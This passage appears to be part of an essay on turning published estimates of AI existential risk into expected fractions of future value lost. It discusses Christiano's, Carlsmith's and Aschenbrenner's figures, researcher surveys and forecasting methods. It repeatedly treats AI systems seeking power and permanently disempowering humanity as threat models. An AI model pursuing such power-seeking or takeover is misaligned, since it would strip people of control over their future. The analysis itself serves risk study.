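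Suppose two views are equally likely to be right, and the loss from takeover is 90 percent on one and 0 percent on the other. The simple average is 45 percent. But this assumes that the future is worth the same amount on both views. If it is worth 100 times as much on the view where takeover loses nothing, the average is

(1 × 90% + 100 × 0%) ÷ 101 = 0.9%

If the future is instead worth 100 times as much on the other view, the average is 89 percent.

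Averaging percentages fails when views disagree about whether the future is better than extinction. Suppose that on an optimistic view the future is worth 1 and a takeover 0.1, while on a pessimistic view the future is worth −1 and a takeover 0. The formula gives losses of 90 and 100 percent, which average to 95 percent. But averaging the values themselves gives 0 for the future and 0.05 for the takeover, so the takeover is a slight improvement.

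The forecaster therefore needs a way to compare amounts of value between moral theories. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, propose weighting each theory's assessment of an option by the probability that the theory is correct. They argue that many theories share a common scale that doesn't depend on any one of them. If such a scale exists, there is a fact about whether the future is worth 100 times as much on one theory as on another, but the forecaster would still have to discover it.

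Greaves and Ord's *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* shows that as the number of lives at stake grows, weighting theories by probability pushes people towards the choices that total and critical-level utilitarians prefer, even if they think those theories are unlikely. For example, if someone gives total utilitarianism a 1 percent chance of being right but the stakes on it are 10,000 times as large as on the alternative, it gets 99 percent of the weight. Total and critical-level utilitarians can still disagree about whether the future is good. Rozendal adds that views which give extra weight to suffering can have equally enormous stakes, so a large future can widen the disagreement instead of resolving it.

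Moorhouse and MacAskill compare several ways of putting moral theories on one scale. The obvious method gives extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1 on every theory. They reject it because it would have nearly eliminated the weight of unbounded views in the 1920s, when astronomers began to realise that the universe humanity could affect was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. The discovery made the best feasible future vastly better on those views, so fixing its value at 1 would have cut their weight to less than a billionth of what it had been. That discovery seems a poor reason to ignore the views on which the size of the universe matters most.

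They find it more plausible to adjust the theories so that every theory's values have the same variance, or spread, across the options. Another approach is to find something two theories agree about. For example, an unbounded view and a view that limits only the value of good things might agree about how bad each unit of suffering is.

Different methods of putting moral theories on a common scale can recommend opposite choices. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, a cautious option has a 90 percent chance of a common-sense utopia, a 5 percent chance of a near-best future and a 5 percent chance of extinction. An ambitious option has a 70 percent chance of a near-best future, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of a dystopia. They divide their confidence evenly among three views: one that sets no limits on value, one that limits how good and how bad outcomes can be, and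 one that limits only how good they can be. If every theory puts extinction at 0 and the best future at 1, the cautious option is far better, and the ambitious one is much worse than extinction. If the theories are scaled to have equal variances, the cautious option is only slightly better. If they are matched by what they agree about, the ambitious option is far better.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude only that, on the methods they find most plausible, unbounded views should have more influence than bounded ones when people choose between options that are all better than extinction. That gives forecasters some reason to move away from a simple average, but it doesn't give them an exchange rate between the views. Until someone can defend one, reporting that takeover loses 90 percent of future value on one view and nothing on the other would be more informative than reporting the average,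 45 percent.

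## What do published AI risk estimates look like on this scale?

To convert a published estimate into expected value lost, readers need to know what question the forecaster was answering and how much moral judgment the answer already includes. If a forecaster gives a probability that AI will kill everyone, readers must still decide how bad that would be, whereas a probability of "existential catastrophe" already depends on the forecaster's judgment about which outcomes are bad enough to count.

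### Converting Christiano's estimates

Estimates that give separate probabilities for separate events are the easiest to convert to this scale. In 2023 Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent, with 15 points from systems that humans build and 7 from smarter systems that those systems build later. He gave another 9 percent to extinction from other causes, such as a more destructive kind of war, soon after AI becomes powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He gave a further 15 percent to other permanent failures during very fast technological change, such as creating a lasting dystopia or making unwise commitments. These add up to a 46 percent chance that humanity has "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" within ten years of building powerful AI.

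Whether a takeover or extinction has happened is mostly a matter of fact, but the 15 percent depends on a judgment about what counts as messing up. Christiano didn't say how much value each outcome would lose, so readers have to multiply each probability by a value weight of their own, which is the fraction of value lost. The table gives takeover a weight of 70 to 90 percent, following Greenblatt's guess that a takeover would preserve 10 to 30 percent of the value of a human-run future. The weights for other failures are illustrative. All losses are measured against a future in which none of these outcomes happens.

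| Outcome | Christiano's probability | Fraction lost | Expected loss (points) | Expected loss if AI successors keep all value (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 70–90% | 15.4–19.8 | 0 |
| Further extinction | 9% | 100% | 9 | 9 |
| Other irreversible failure | 15% | 50–100% | 7.5–15 | 7.5–15 |
| Total | 46% | | 31.9–43.8 | 16.5–24 |

The last column assumes that a world run by AI systems would be worth as much as one run by humans. This moral assumption cuts the expected loss roughly in half without changing any of the probabilities.

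Christiano did not choose any of these weights. In 2018 he guessed that unaligned AI would recover about a quarter of the value at stake, though he may have changed his mind since. That guess implies a weight of 75 percent for takeover and a total expected loss of 33 to 40.5 percent.

Raising the weight for other failures from 50 to 100 percent adds 7.5 points to the expected loss, while raising the weight for takeover from 70 to 90 percent adds only 4.4. Even 100 percent may be too low for other failures, because some dystopias could be worse than extinction. The 9 percent for further extinction is also uncertain, because Christiano had estimated the chance that most people die and assumed that the chance of extinction was about the same, which he later called imprecise. If humanity would recover fully in a third of those cases, the expected loss would fall by 3 points.

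Christiano asked readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure. He said he might give 50 percent one day, 66 percent the next and 33 percent the day after. If his 46 percent moved between 33 and 66 percent and the mix of outcomes stayed the same, the expected loss would range from about 23 to 63 percent. The table includes decimals only so that readers can check the arithmetic.

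The conversion works because the three outcomes don't overlap. Christiano also gave a 20 percent chance that most people die within ten years of powerful AI, but 11 of those 20 points are deaths in a takeover. Adding the 20 percent to his 22 percent for takeover would count those 11 points twice and give 42 percent, when the chance that at least one of the two happens is 31 percent.

### What the surveys of AI researchers asked

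Surveys often combine several outcomes in one question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. About 15 percent of those contacted took part. One group of 1,321 gave the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent.

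Respondents have to decide for themselves how bad disempowerment must be to count as "similarly" severe. Suppose two researchers both expect a 4 percent chance of extinction and a 12 percent chance that people permanently lose power but live comfortably. The first thinks comfortable disempowerment would lose 95 percent of the future's value, so they count it and answer 16 percent. The second thinks it would lose 20 percent, so they don't count it and answer 4 percent. Their answers differ even though they agree about what will happen. On the scale, the first expects a loss of 15.4 percent and the second a loss of 6.4 percent, so the second researcher's answer leaves out more than a third of the loss they expect.

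Grace and colleagues also asked about the overall long-run effect of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assumed that such machines would exist at some point and divided 100 percent probability among five outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent, and the mean was 9 percent.

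AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* reports that respondents in the 2022 survey round gave, on average, a 24 percent probability to extremely good outcomes, 26 percent to outcomes that are good on balance, 18 percent to more or less neutral ones, 17 percent to ones that are bad on balance and 14 percent to extremely bad ones. This survey question comes closest to asking for a whole distribution of value, but nobody attached values to the categories.

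Converting these averages to an expected loss depends on what "neutral" means. It could mean that AI leaves a good future about as good as it would have been anyway. In that case, if an on-balance bad outcome loses 10 percent of the value and an extremely bad one loses all of it, the expected loss is 14 + 1.7 = 15.7 percent. "Neutral" could also mean that the future is worth no more than extinction. The neutral, bad and extremely bad outcomes would then each lose at least 100 percent of the value, and together they would contribute at least 49 percentage points to the expected loss.

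Wording also changed the probabilities themselves. When Grace and colleagues asked a different group about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans failing to control AI systems, the median rose to 10 percent and the mean to 19.4 percent, although AI advances could also cause such an outcome in other ways. A third group, asked about only the next 100 years, had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 14.4 percent. The mean of 9 percent for "extremely bad" outcomes is lower than all three means, although that category should include extinction and anything comparable to it. Grace and colleagues mention a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. An error in a value weight may be fairly small compared with these effects.

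Newer figures come from less typical groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard audience whose mean answer to an adapted version of the question was 50.5 percent before the event began. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most, and they chose from ranges instead of writing in a number. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, three-quarters of a group of forecasters gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10 percent chance. In 2023, 38 percent of the researchers gave them at least 10 percent. Epoch AI likens these forecasters to junior AI professionals whose views are common in the AI safety community. Neither result shows whether AI researchers in general have become more pessimistic. The group behind the researcher surveys ran another in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the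 results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

### Carlsmith's separate premise

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, made the value judgment a separate step. He divided the argument for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. The last premise is that permanent, unintended disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, which he defines as an event that greatly lowers the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach.

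Leopold Aschenbrenner reviewed the work a few months later in *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021). He accepted three of the probabilities and lowered the other three. Each running product in the table is the probability that all the premises up to that point are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Running product | Aschenbrenner | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand how to gain power | 65% | 65% | 25% | 25% |
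| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 80% | 20% |
| Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 40% | 8% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 65% | 5.2% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 20% | 1.04% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 50% | 0.52% |

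In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from about 5 percent to more than 10 percent. He had already warned that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

Because the value judgment is separate, a reader can remove it and start from the 5.4 percent chance of disempowerment. Carlsmith's 95 percent is the probability that the loss would be drastic, and it doesn't specify how large the loss would be. Suppose the drastic cases lose 90 percent of the future's value on average and the remaining 5 percent of cases lose 20 percent. Disempowerment would then lose 86.5 percent of the future's value on average, and the expected loss would be 4.7 percent. If the drastic cases lose only 60 percent, those figures fall to 58 percent and 3.1 percent.

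Carlsmith wrote that he hadn't thought very much about the last premise, and other people disagree with him about it a great deal. In *Superforecasting the premises*, he reports that a group of superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, gave it only 40 percent. They put the overall chance of catastrophe at 1 percent, compared with his 5 percent. Moral disagreement explains only part of that difference, because they also gave the disempowerment premise 5 percent, while he gave it 40.

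Aschenbrenner had two reasons for choosing 50 percent. He thought people would stop any AI system with really bad goals, so most of the systems that did take over would be only slightly misaligned. An AI that maximised economic output might neglect opera, but the result would be more like a disliked political party winning power than a Nazi victory. He also thought AI systems might well end up with better values than humans, since evolution, also a crude process, produced human morality.

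Carlsmith replied that people would probably lose power because they couldn't stop it, rather than because the systems seemed harmless. He expected the systems' goals to have little to do with what humans care about, for example maximising clicks on websites. He also suspected that Aschenbrenner was pessimistic about humanity's future without an AI catastrophe. If so, they partly disagreed about the baseline. A world run by an AI that maximises economic output loses a lot compared with a flourishing human future, but may lose nothing compared with one that Aschenbrenner describes as "sedentary and decadent and stuck on this planet".

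### Counting a moral judgment twice

Aschenbrenner's answers also show how easily people can discount the same outcome twice. He gave 20 percent for disempowerment, explaining that he was "mostly counting only disempowerment that is catastrophic", and then gave a 50 percent chance that this disempowerment would be catastrophic. With Carlsmith's figure for the first premise, his answers imply a 2.7 percent chance of disempowerment and a 1.35 percent chance of existential catastrophe. If he counted only catastrophic disempowerment, the last premise should have been 100 percent and the total 2.7 percent.

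He partly recognized the problem, writing that he would have chosen a figure below 50 percent if he had counted milder cases in the previous step. Some of the 50 percent may also reflect his separate view that AI systems could have better values than ours. His estimate is therefore probably too low on his own assumptions, though by less than half.

A reader can make the same mistake when converting someone else's estimate. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20 percent chance of AI takeover, and that half of takeovers would lose 90 percent of the future's value and the other half 10 percent. Takeover then has a value weight of 50 percent, and the expected loss is 10 percent. But the forecaster counts only the worse kind of takeover as an existential catastrophe, and so publishes a 10 percent chance of existential catastrophe. A reader who multiplies that probability by the 50 percent weight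 gets an expected loss of 5 percent, half the correct answer.

The published 10 percent excludes the milder takeovers, so multiplying it by the average loss in the remaining cases, 90 percent, gives an expected loss of 9 percentage points. The milder takeovers add a 10 percent chance of losing 10 percent, or 1 point, for a total of 10. Readers can't calculate this total if a forecaster publishes only the chance of existential catastrophe, because they also need to know how likely the milder takeovers are and how much value would be lost in them.

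### Estimates worded in terms of value

Ord's 1 in 10 for unaligned AI already contains a value judgment, because it covers more than extinction. People who repeat his figures sometimes leave this out. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) lists what are evidently his estimates for other dangers, such as 1 in 30 for an engineered pandemic, as probabilities of human extinction. Someone who read the 1 in 10 that way would count every outcome it covers as a 100 percent loss of future value, including futures in which people survive under a permanent regime.

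For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) surveyed 135 AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020 and received 75 replies. They used Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe, which includes cases where humanity survives but falls permanently and drastically short of its potential, and counted any such catastrophe that better decisions about AI could have avoided. One of the organisers reported a mean probability of 23 percent and a median of 10 percent in a comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results*. The organiser suspected that some respondents had answered only about extinction.

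In May 2021, Bensinger sent a survey to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied (*“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, 2021). He asked how likely the future was to be "drastically less" valuable overall than it could have been, for each of two reasons. For too little technical safety research, the mean was about 30 percent and the median 20 percent. For AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended, the mean was about 40 percent and the median 30 percent.

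Bensinger's respondents gave higher figures than Clarke's, although Clarke's question covered more causes. About a fifth of Bensinger's respondents who named an employer worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, known for its pessimism about AI, compared with about 2 percent of Clarke's. Bensinger pointed out that Clarke's survey offered fourteen answers below 10 percent and only two above 90 percent, which may have made low answers seem more normal. The organiser of Clarke's survey added that a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been sounds more likely than an existential catastrophe.

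In his question about safety research, Bensinger asked respondents to compare our future with that of a similar world that made an enormous effort on the problem, for example by having ten thousand researchers work on it for the equivalent of 200 years. His question about unintended behaviour didn't specify a baseline, and one respondent asked which worlds to compare. Another answered 50 percent but would have answered 15 percent if the question had excluded futures that fall short only because AI never becomes advanced enough. A third wasn't sure whether "drastically less" included a wonderful future that could have been far better still, and so gave an answer between those for the two readings.

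Bensinger later explained in the comments that he meant a large relative loss. Losing 10 percent of the galaxies humanity could reach would clearly count, but losing one galaxy wouldn't. Ten percent is a much lower threshold than Greaves's 50 or 90 percent.

In an interview with Wiblin recorded in August 2025, the computer scientist David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, put the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70 to 80 percent. The interview's summary defines doom as "the destruction of much of what humanity values". Duvenaud grants that the beings who replace us might be "pretty cool", in which case there would be little to worry about. That future might not count as doom under this definition, so lowering his figure to allow for good successors could count the same possibility twice.

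None of these four estimates includes an average loss, but a reader who knows how large a loss had to be to count can work out the minimum. The table gives this minimum in percentage points, ignoring any gains from futures better than the baseline.

| Estimate | Probability | If a 10% loss counts | If only a 50% loss counts | If only a 90% loss counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 10% | 1 | 5 | 9 |
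| Clarke and colleagues, mean | 23% | 2.3 | 11.5 | 20.7 |
| Bensinger, unintended behaviour, mean | 40% | 4 | 20 | 36 |
| Duvenaud, midpoint | 75% | 7.5 | 37.5 | 67.5 |

Bensinger's respondents gave a probability four times as high as Ord's. But if they counted any loss of 10 percent or more and Ord counted only losses of at least 50 percent, their minimum expected loss is 4 points and Ord's is 5. Both expected losses could be much larger than these minimums, and the published figures don't show which is greater.

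Short public statements by prominent people are even harder to convert. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as saying in 2023 that there was a 20 percent chance that AI "turns out catastrophic". It also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, giving a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". An AI-assisted war that killed a billion people would surely fit both descriptions. If humanity recovered fully after 500 years and survived for a billion more, the war would destroy at most about 0.00005 percent of the future's value, assuming that every year is worth the same. The expected loss could be close to the published figures or close to zero, depending on how much of their probability Bengio and Amodei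 meant for disasters of that kind.

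## Should forecasters report expected value lost?

Forecasters could spare readers these conversions by publishing the expected loss themselves. The main argument for this is that anyone who chooses between different kinds of risk is already assuming something about how bad they are relative to each other. Suppose a funder who cares only about the expected loss can pay for a project that cuts the chance of extinction from 5 to 4 percent, or one that cuts the chance of AI takeover from 15 to 12 percent. If they pick the takeover project, they are treating takeover as at least a third as bad as extinction. If they then prefer the extinction project to one that cuts the chance of lock-in from 10 to 8 percent, they are treating lock-in as at most half as bad as extinction.

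The funder may never have thought about either number, and nobody can criticise a hidden number. Even Cremer and Kemp (2024), who want to keep value out of risk estimates, say in *Democratising Risk* that Bostrom's open commitment to particular values has the advantage of transparency, because readers can more easily reject a researcher's perspective when they know the values behind it.

This shows that someone has to weigh the outcomes, but not that forecasters should do it. People who are good at judging probabilities may not be especially good at judging how valuable a future would be.

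### Whose values?

Cremer and Kemp argue that the leading definitions of existential risk, including the one based on expected value, rest on three beliefs that few people share: total utilitarianism, transhumanism and strong longtermism. Transhumanism sees value in humans becoming something beyond what they are now. Strong longtermism holds that, at least in some situations, the best choice is the one with the best expected effects on the far future. They cite a survey in which only 23.6 percent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. They have no comparable figure for the general public, and they say that an unrepresentative view isn't necessarily wrong. They worry that a small and influential group will decide which risks everyone else should run.

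Their clearest example is a future in which humans live sustainably and fairly for the next billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's original definition puts this in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

People who use the scale don't have to accept that verdict. For Cotton-Barratt and Ord, "value" means whatever we care about, so a person who would be delighted with the billion quiet years can score them as no loss, while someone who wants to fill the galaxies can score them as a loss of nearly 100 percent. Cremer and Kemp accept that the newer definitions are neutral in theory, but they think the neutrality hides values in practice. Ord leaves "potential" open, yet the last chapter of his book dwells on spreading through space. He also wants humanity to make itself safe before it holds a "Long Reflection" on its potential, but Cremer and Kemp object that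 nobody can identify the threats to our potential without first deciding what it is.

This is a strong objection to publishing a total without the weights behind it. It is much weaker if the forecaster also publishes the weights, because readers can then substitute their own. Some moral assumptions remain even then, because adding up expected losses treats a guaranteed loss of 10 percent as being as bad as a one-in-ten chance of losing everything, and ignores how the loss comes about.

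### A shorter future or a worse one?

The forum writer Arepo has nearly the opposite complaint. In *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, Arepo wants people to use expected value more and thinks the term "existential catastrophe" makes this harder. The term covers a civilisation that lasts until the end of the universe but has much less welfare than it could have had. It also covers people who stay on Earth, living happily until the Sun dies, because their moral views give them no reason to create more people elsewhere. Arepo disagrees with those views but calls it "needlessly biasing" to define adopting them as a catastrophe. Arepo would ask separately how much life the future will contain and how good that life will be.

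An estimate of lost value combines how long the future lasts with how good it is. A future that lasts half as long as expected and one that lasts the full time but is half as good both lose 50 percent. People trying to prevent the loss need to know which to expect, so forecasters should say how much of the loss comes from a shorter future and how much from a worse one.

One commenter agreed that the questions are distinct but thought that changing "existential risk" to mean extinction would confuse people, because so much has been written using the broader meaning. Arepo suggested using new terms instead.

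### Can anyone score the forecast?

People judge forecasters by comparing their probabilities with what happens. The Brier score, for example, squares the gap between the probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 70 percent scores 0.09 and one who gave it 60 percent scores 0.16. Average scores over many questions show which forecasters are better. But a forecast that AI will destroy 25 percent of the future's expected value can't be scored this way, because no event will ever show whether it did.

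Forecasts of extinction have a similar problem, since nobody would be left to score them if extinction happened. One partial solution is to score forecasts of earlier events that bear on the long-term question. In *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), 21 experts and three superforecasters named events that would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The researchers turned these into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how much each answer would change their minds.

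One of the most informative questions was about "administrative disempowerment". The answer is yes if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do any of several things, such as freezing the assets of at least 1 percent of the population for over a year, or preventing at least 5 percent of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Results like these could help show whose probabilities to trust, but the ranking of the questions is rough because there were so few forecasters.

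Another solution is to ask forecasters what a panel of people will say later, as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has done. In a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a reader objected that the institute had reported the answers to one question as probabilities, although it hadn't asked for probabilities. The institute changed the wording, and its report now says that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will say that AI in 2030 most closely matches the "rapid" scenario.

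Forecasters could also predict what value weight a future panel will give to takeover, and somebody could score those predictions. But the scores would measure how well forecasters predict the panel's opinion, which could be wrong.

Neither method tests the moral part of an expected loss. If a forecaster's total seems far too high in 20 years, they can always say that their probabilities were right and that their critics have different values.

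### Describing events instead

A purely descriptive definition avoids words like "value" and "desirable" and names events that people could observe. Greaves reports that Cotton-Barratt and Ord both suggested to her that this might have advantages. Some scientific settings discourage explicit value judgments, and people with different values might find such a definition easier to agree on.

Greaves isn't persuaded by either reason. Scientists can keep a definition based on value and still study particular events, such as an AI-backed lock-in, in neutral terms. A shared description also doesn't settle the moral disagreement, because people who agree about which events count can still disagree about how bad they are. Choosing the events takes moral and factual judgment too. She does think a more descriptive definition can focus attention on the most important cases, though it covers fewer of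 them.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives examples of such questions. In May and June 2026, the institute asked LEAP's forecasters about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 10 percent if AI progress by 2030 is rapid, and at 2 percent if it is slow. Other questions asked about smaller disasters, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and about how many of the ten largest economies will be rated authoritarian in a published democracy index.

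The forecasters also estimated the chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count, because Anthropic had already released them. The distinction may seem fussy, but it lets people agree on whether the forecasted event happened.

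These questions are precise, but they leave out much of what people fear. A country that the index classes as authoritarian in 2040 could be free again in 2045, so the question doesn't measure lock-in. An AI takeover that killed nobody would not count as a catastrophe. Arepo also points out that thresholds based on deaths assume that deadlier events do more lasting damage, which needs to be argued for.

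The same difficulty arose in an earlier study, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*. The organisers wanted a definition closer to Ord's but couldn't find satisfactory criteria for a permanent dystopia, so they settled on extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either a world economy below $1 trillion a year or a population below one million. This definition excludes a takeover that leaves millions of people alive in a booming economy.

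On the narrow question, experts who were worried about AI gave this outcome a 20 percent chance by 2100, while a sceptical group made up mainly of superforecasters gave it 0.12 percent. Neither group had to judge how bad the outcome would be, so the gap is mostly a disagreement about facts. The two groups would expect the same loss from it only if the worried experts thought it less than a hundredth as bad as the sceptics did.

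### Let readers choose the weights

As a compromise, forecasters could publish a separate probability for each outcome and let readers supply the value weights. Suppose a forecaster publishes the probabilities in the table, and two readers, Ruth and Omar, accept them. Both count extinction as a 100 percent loss and measure losses against a future without catastrophe.

| Outcome | Probability | Ruth's weight | Ruth's expected loss (points) | Omar's weight | Omar's expected loss (points) |
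|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 5% | 100% | 5 | 100% | 5 |
| AI takeover | 15% | 100% | 15 | 20% | 3 |
| Lock-in | 10% | 50% | 5 | 70% | 7 |
| Total | 30% | | 25 | | 15 |

Ruth and Omar agree about what is likely to happen, so the 10-point gap comes entirely from their weights. They would also choose different priorities. Takeover makes up three-fifths of Ruth's expected loss, while Omar's largest concern is lock-in.

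If forecasters publish only their totals, identical totals can also hide a disagreement. Suppose Ines shares Ruth's weights but puts extinction at 3 percent, takeover at 12 percent and lock-in at 20 percent. Her expected loss is 3 + 12 + 10 = 25 percent, the same as Ruth's, although they disagree about all three probabilities.

When people disagree about both facts and values, there may be no single way to determine how much of the gap between their totals comes from each. Suppose Omar keeps his weights but changes his probabilities to 5 percent for extinction, 5 percent for takeover and 20 percent for lock-in. His total rises to 20 percent, 5 points below Ruth's. If Ruth adopted his probabilities and kept her weights, her total would also be 20 percent, so their disagreement about facts seems to explain the whole gap. But if she adopted his weights and kept her probabilities, her total would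 fall to 15 percent, so their disagreement about values seems to explain more than the whole gap. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the effect of changing a weight depends on the probability it multiplies.

The weights can also reflect beliefs about facts. Omar may have chosen 20 percent for takeover because he expects AI systems to treat people well. To find out, the forecaster could split the original 15 percent into a 10 percent chance of a takeover that leaves people comfortable and a 5 percent chance of one that leaves them poor and oppressed. If Omar gives these weights of 5 and 50 percent, his expected loss from takeover is 0.5 + 2.5 = 3 points, as before. Someone with the same values who thought the comfortable kind had a 5 percent chance and the oppressive kind 10 percent would expect to lose 5.25 points. Without the split, that person would report a weight of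 35 percent for takeover and appear to have different values from Omar.

A few well-chosen categories of outcome would remove a lot of confusion, even though forecasters can't divide outcomes indefinitely. Some of the most important differences, such as whether AI successors are conscious, may be impossible to observe.

This format fits well with Cremer and Kemp's recommendations. They want researchers to study the chances of extinction and other catastrophes separately from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. They also want ordinary citizens to deliberate about which risks are worth taking. A citizens' assembly could debate the weights while using the same probabilities as everyone else. The forecaster would still have some influence over the result by choosing which outcomes to list, because an omitted outcome adds nothing to the total, however much the citizens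 care about it.

### Consent, rights and people alive now

Even a total based on a reader's own weights is a poor guide to which actions are permissible. Cremer and Kemp discuss Bostrom's idea that some future technologies could be so dangerous that preventing disaster would require constant surveillance, perhaps with everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. If this would lower the expected loss from 25 to 20 percent, someone could accept both numbers and still think that governments have no right to impose the tags. Including lost privacy in the total wouldn't fully answer this objection, since people who believe in rights usually think that a government may not do certain things even when they would improve the total.

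Expected value lost also fails to reflect whether people consented to the risk. If a company builds an AI system that adds one percentage point to the expected loss, the total is the same whether people voted to accept the risk or the company never asked them.

If the weights depend mainly on the far future, a total also barely reflects harm to people alive now. Cremer and Kemp warn that this kind of calculation could favour sacrificing a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of a vast future civilisation, a trade they think ordinary citizens would be very unlikely to consider. Forecasters can at least report the chance of mass death separately, as the Forecasting Research Institute does. A catastrophe that met the institute's threshold would kill more than 800 million of the roughly 8 billion people alive, yet it might barely change the total.
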